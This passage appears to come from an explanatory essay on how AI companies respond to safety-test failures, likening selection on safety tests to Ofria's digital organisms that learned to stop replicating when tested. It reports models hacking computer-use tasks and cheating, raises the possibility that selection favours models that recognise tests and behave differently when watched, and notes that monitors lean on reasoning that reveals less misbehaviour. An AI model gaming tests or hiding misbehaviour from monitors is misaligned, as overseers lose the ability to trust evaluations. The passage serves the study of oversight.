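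Developers often change the training instead of just trying again. After finding the faults in its computer-use tasks, Anthropic added training tasks that discourage hacking. OpenAI says it didn't design training tasks to target its test with the off-limits system, although its training does penalise cheating elsewhere. Over several generations, companies keep the training methods whose models test well and modify the others. This amounts to an evolutionary search over training methods, with the safety tests as part of the fitness function.

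Ofria's search produced digital organisms that stopped replicating when tested. Repeatedly selecting models on safety tests could similarly favour those that recognise the tests, even if no developer intends it. Falling failure rates and more frequent suspicion of being tested would be consistent with this, but also with models becoming better behaved and more perceptive.

The equivalent of Ofria's solution for AI companies is to monitor real use and check whether serious misbehaviour falls there as fast as it does in tests. OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra in which the model has tools. But the monitors rely partly on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs.
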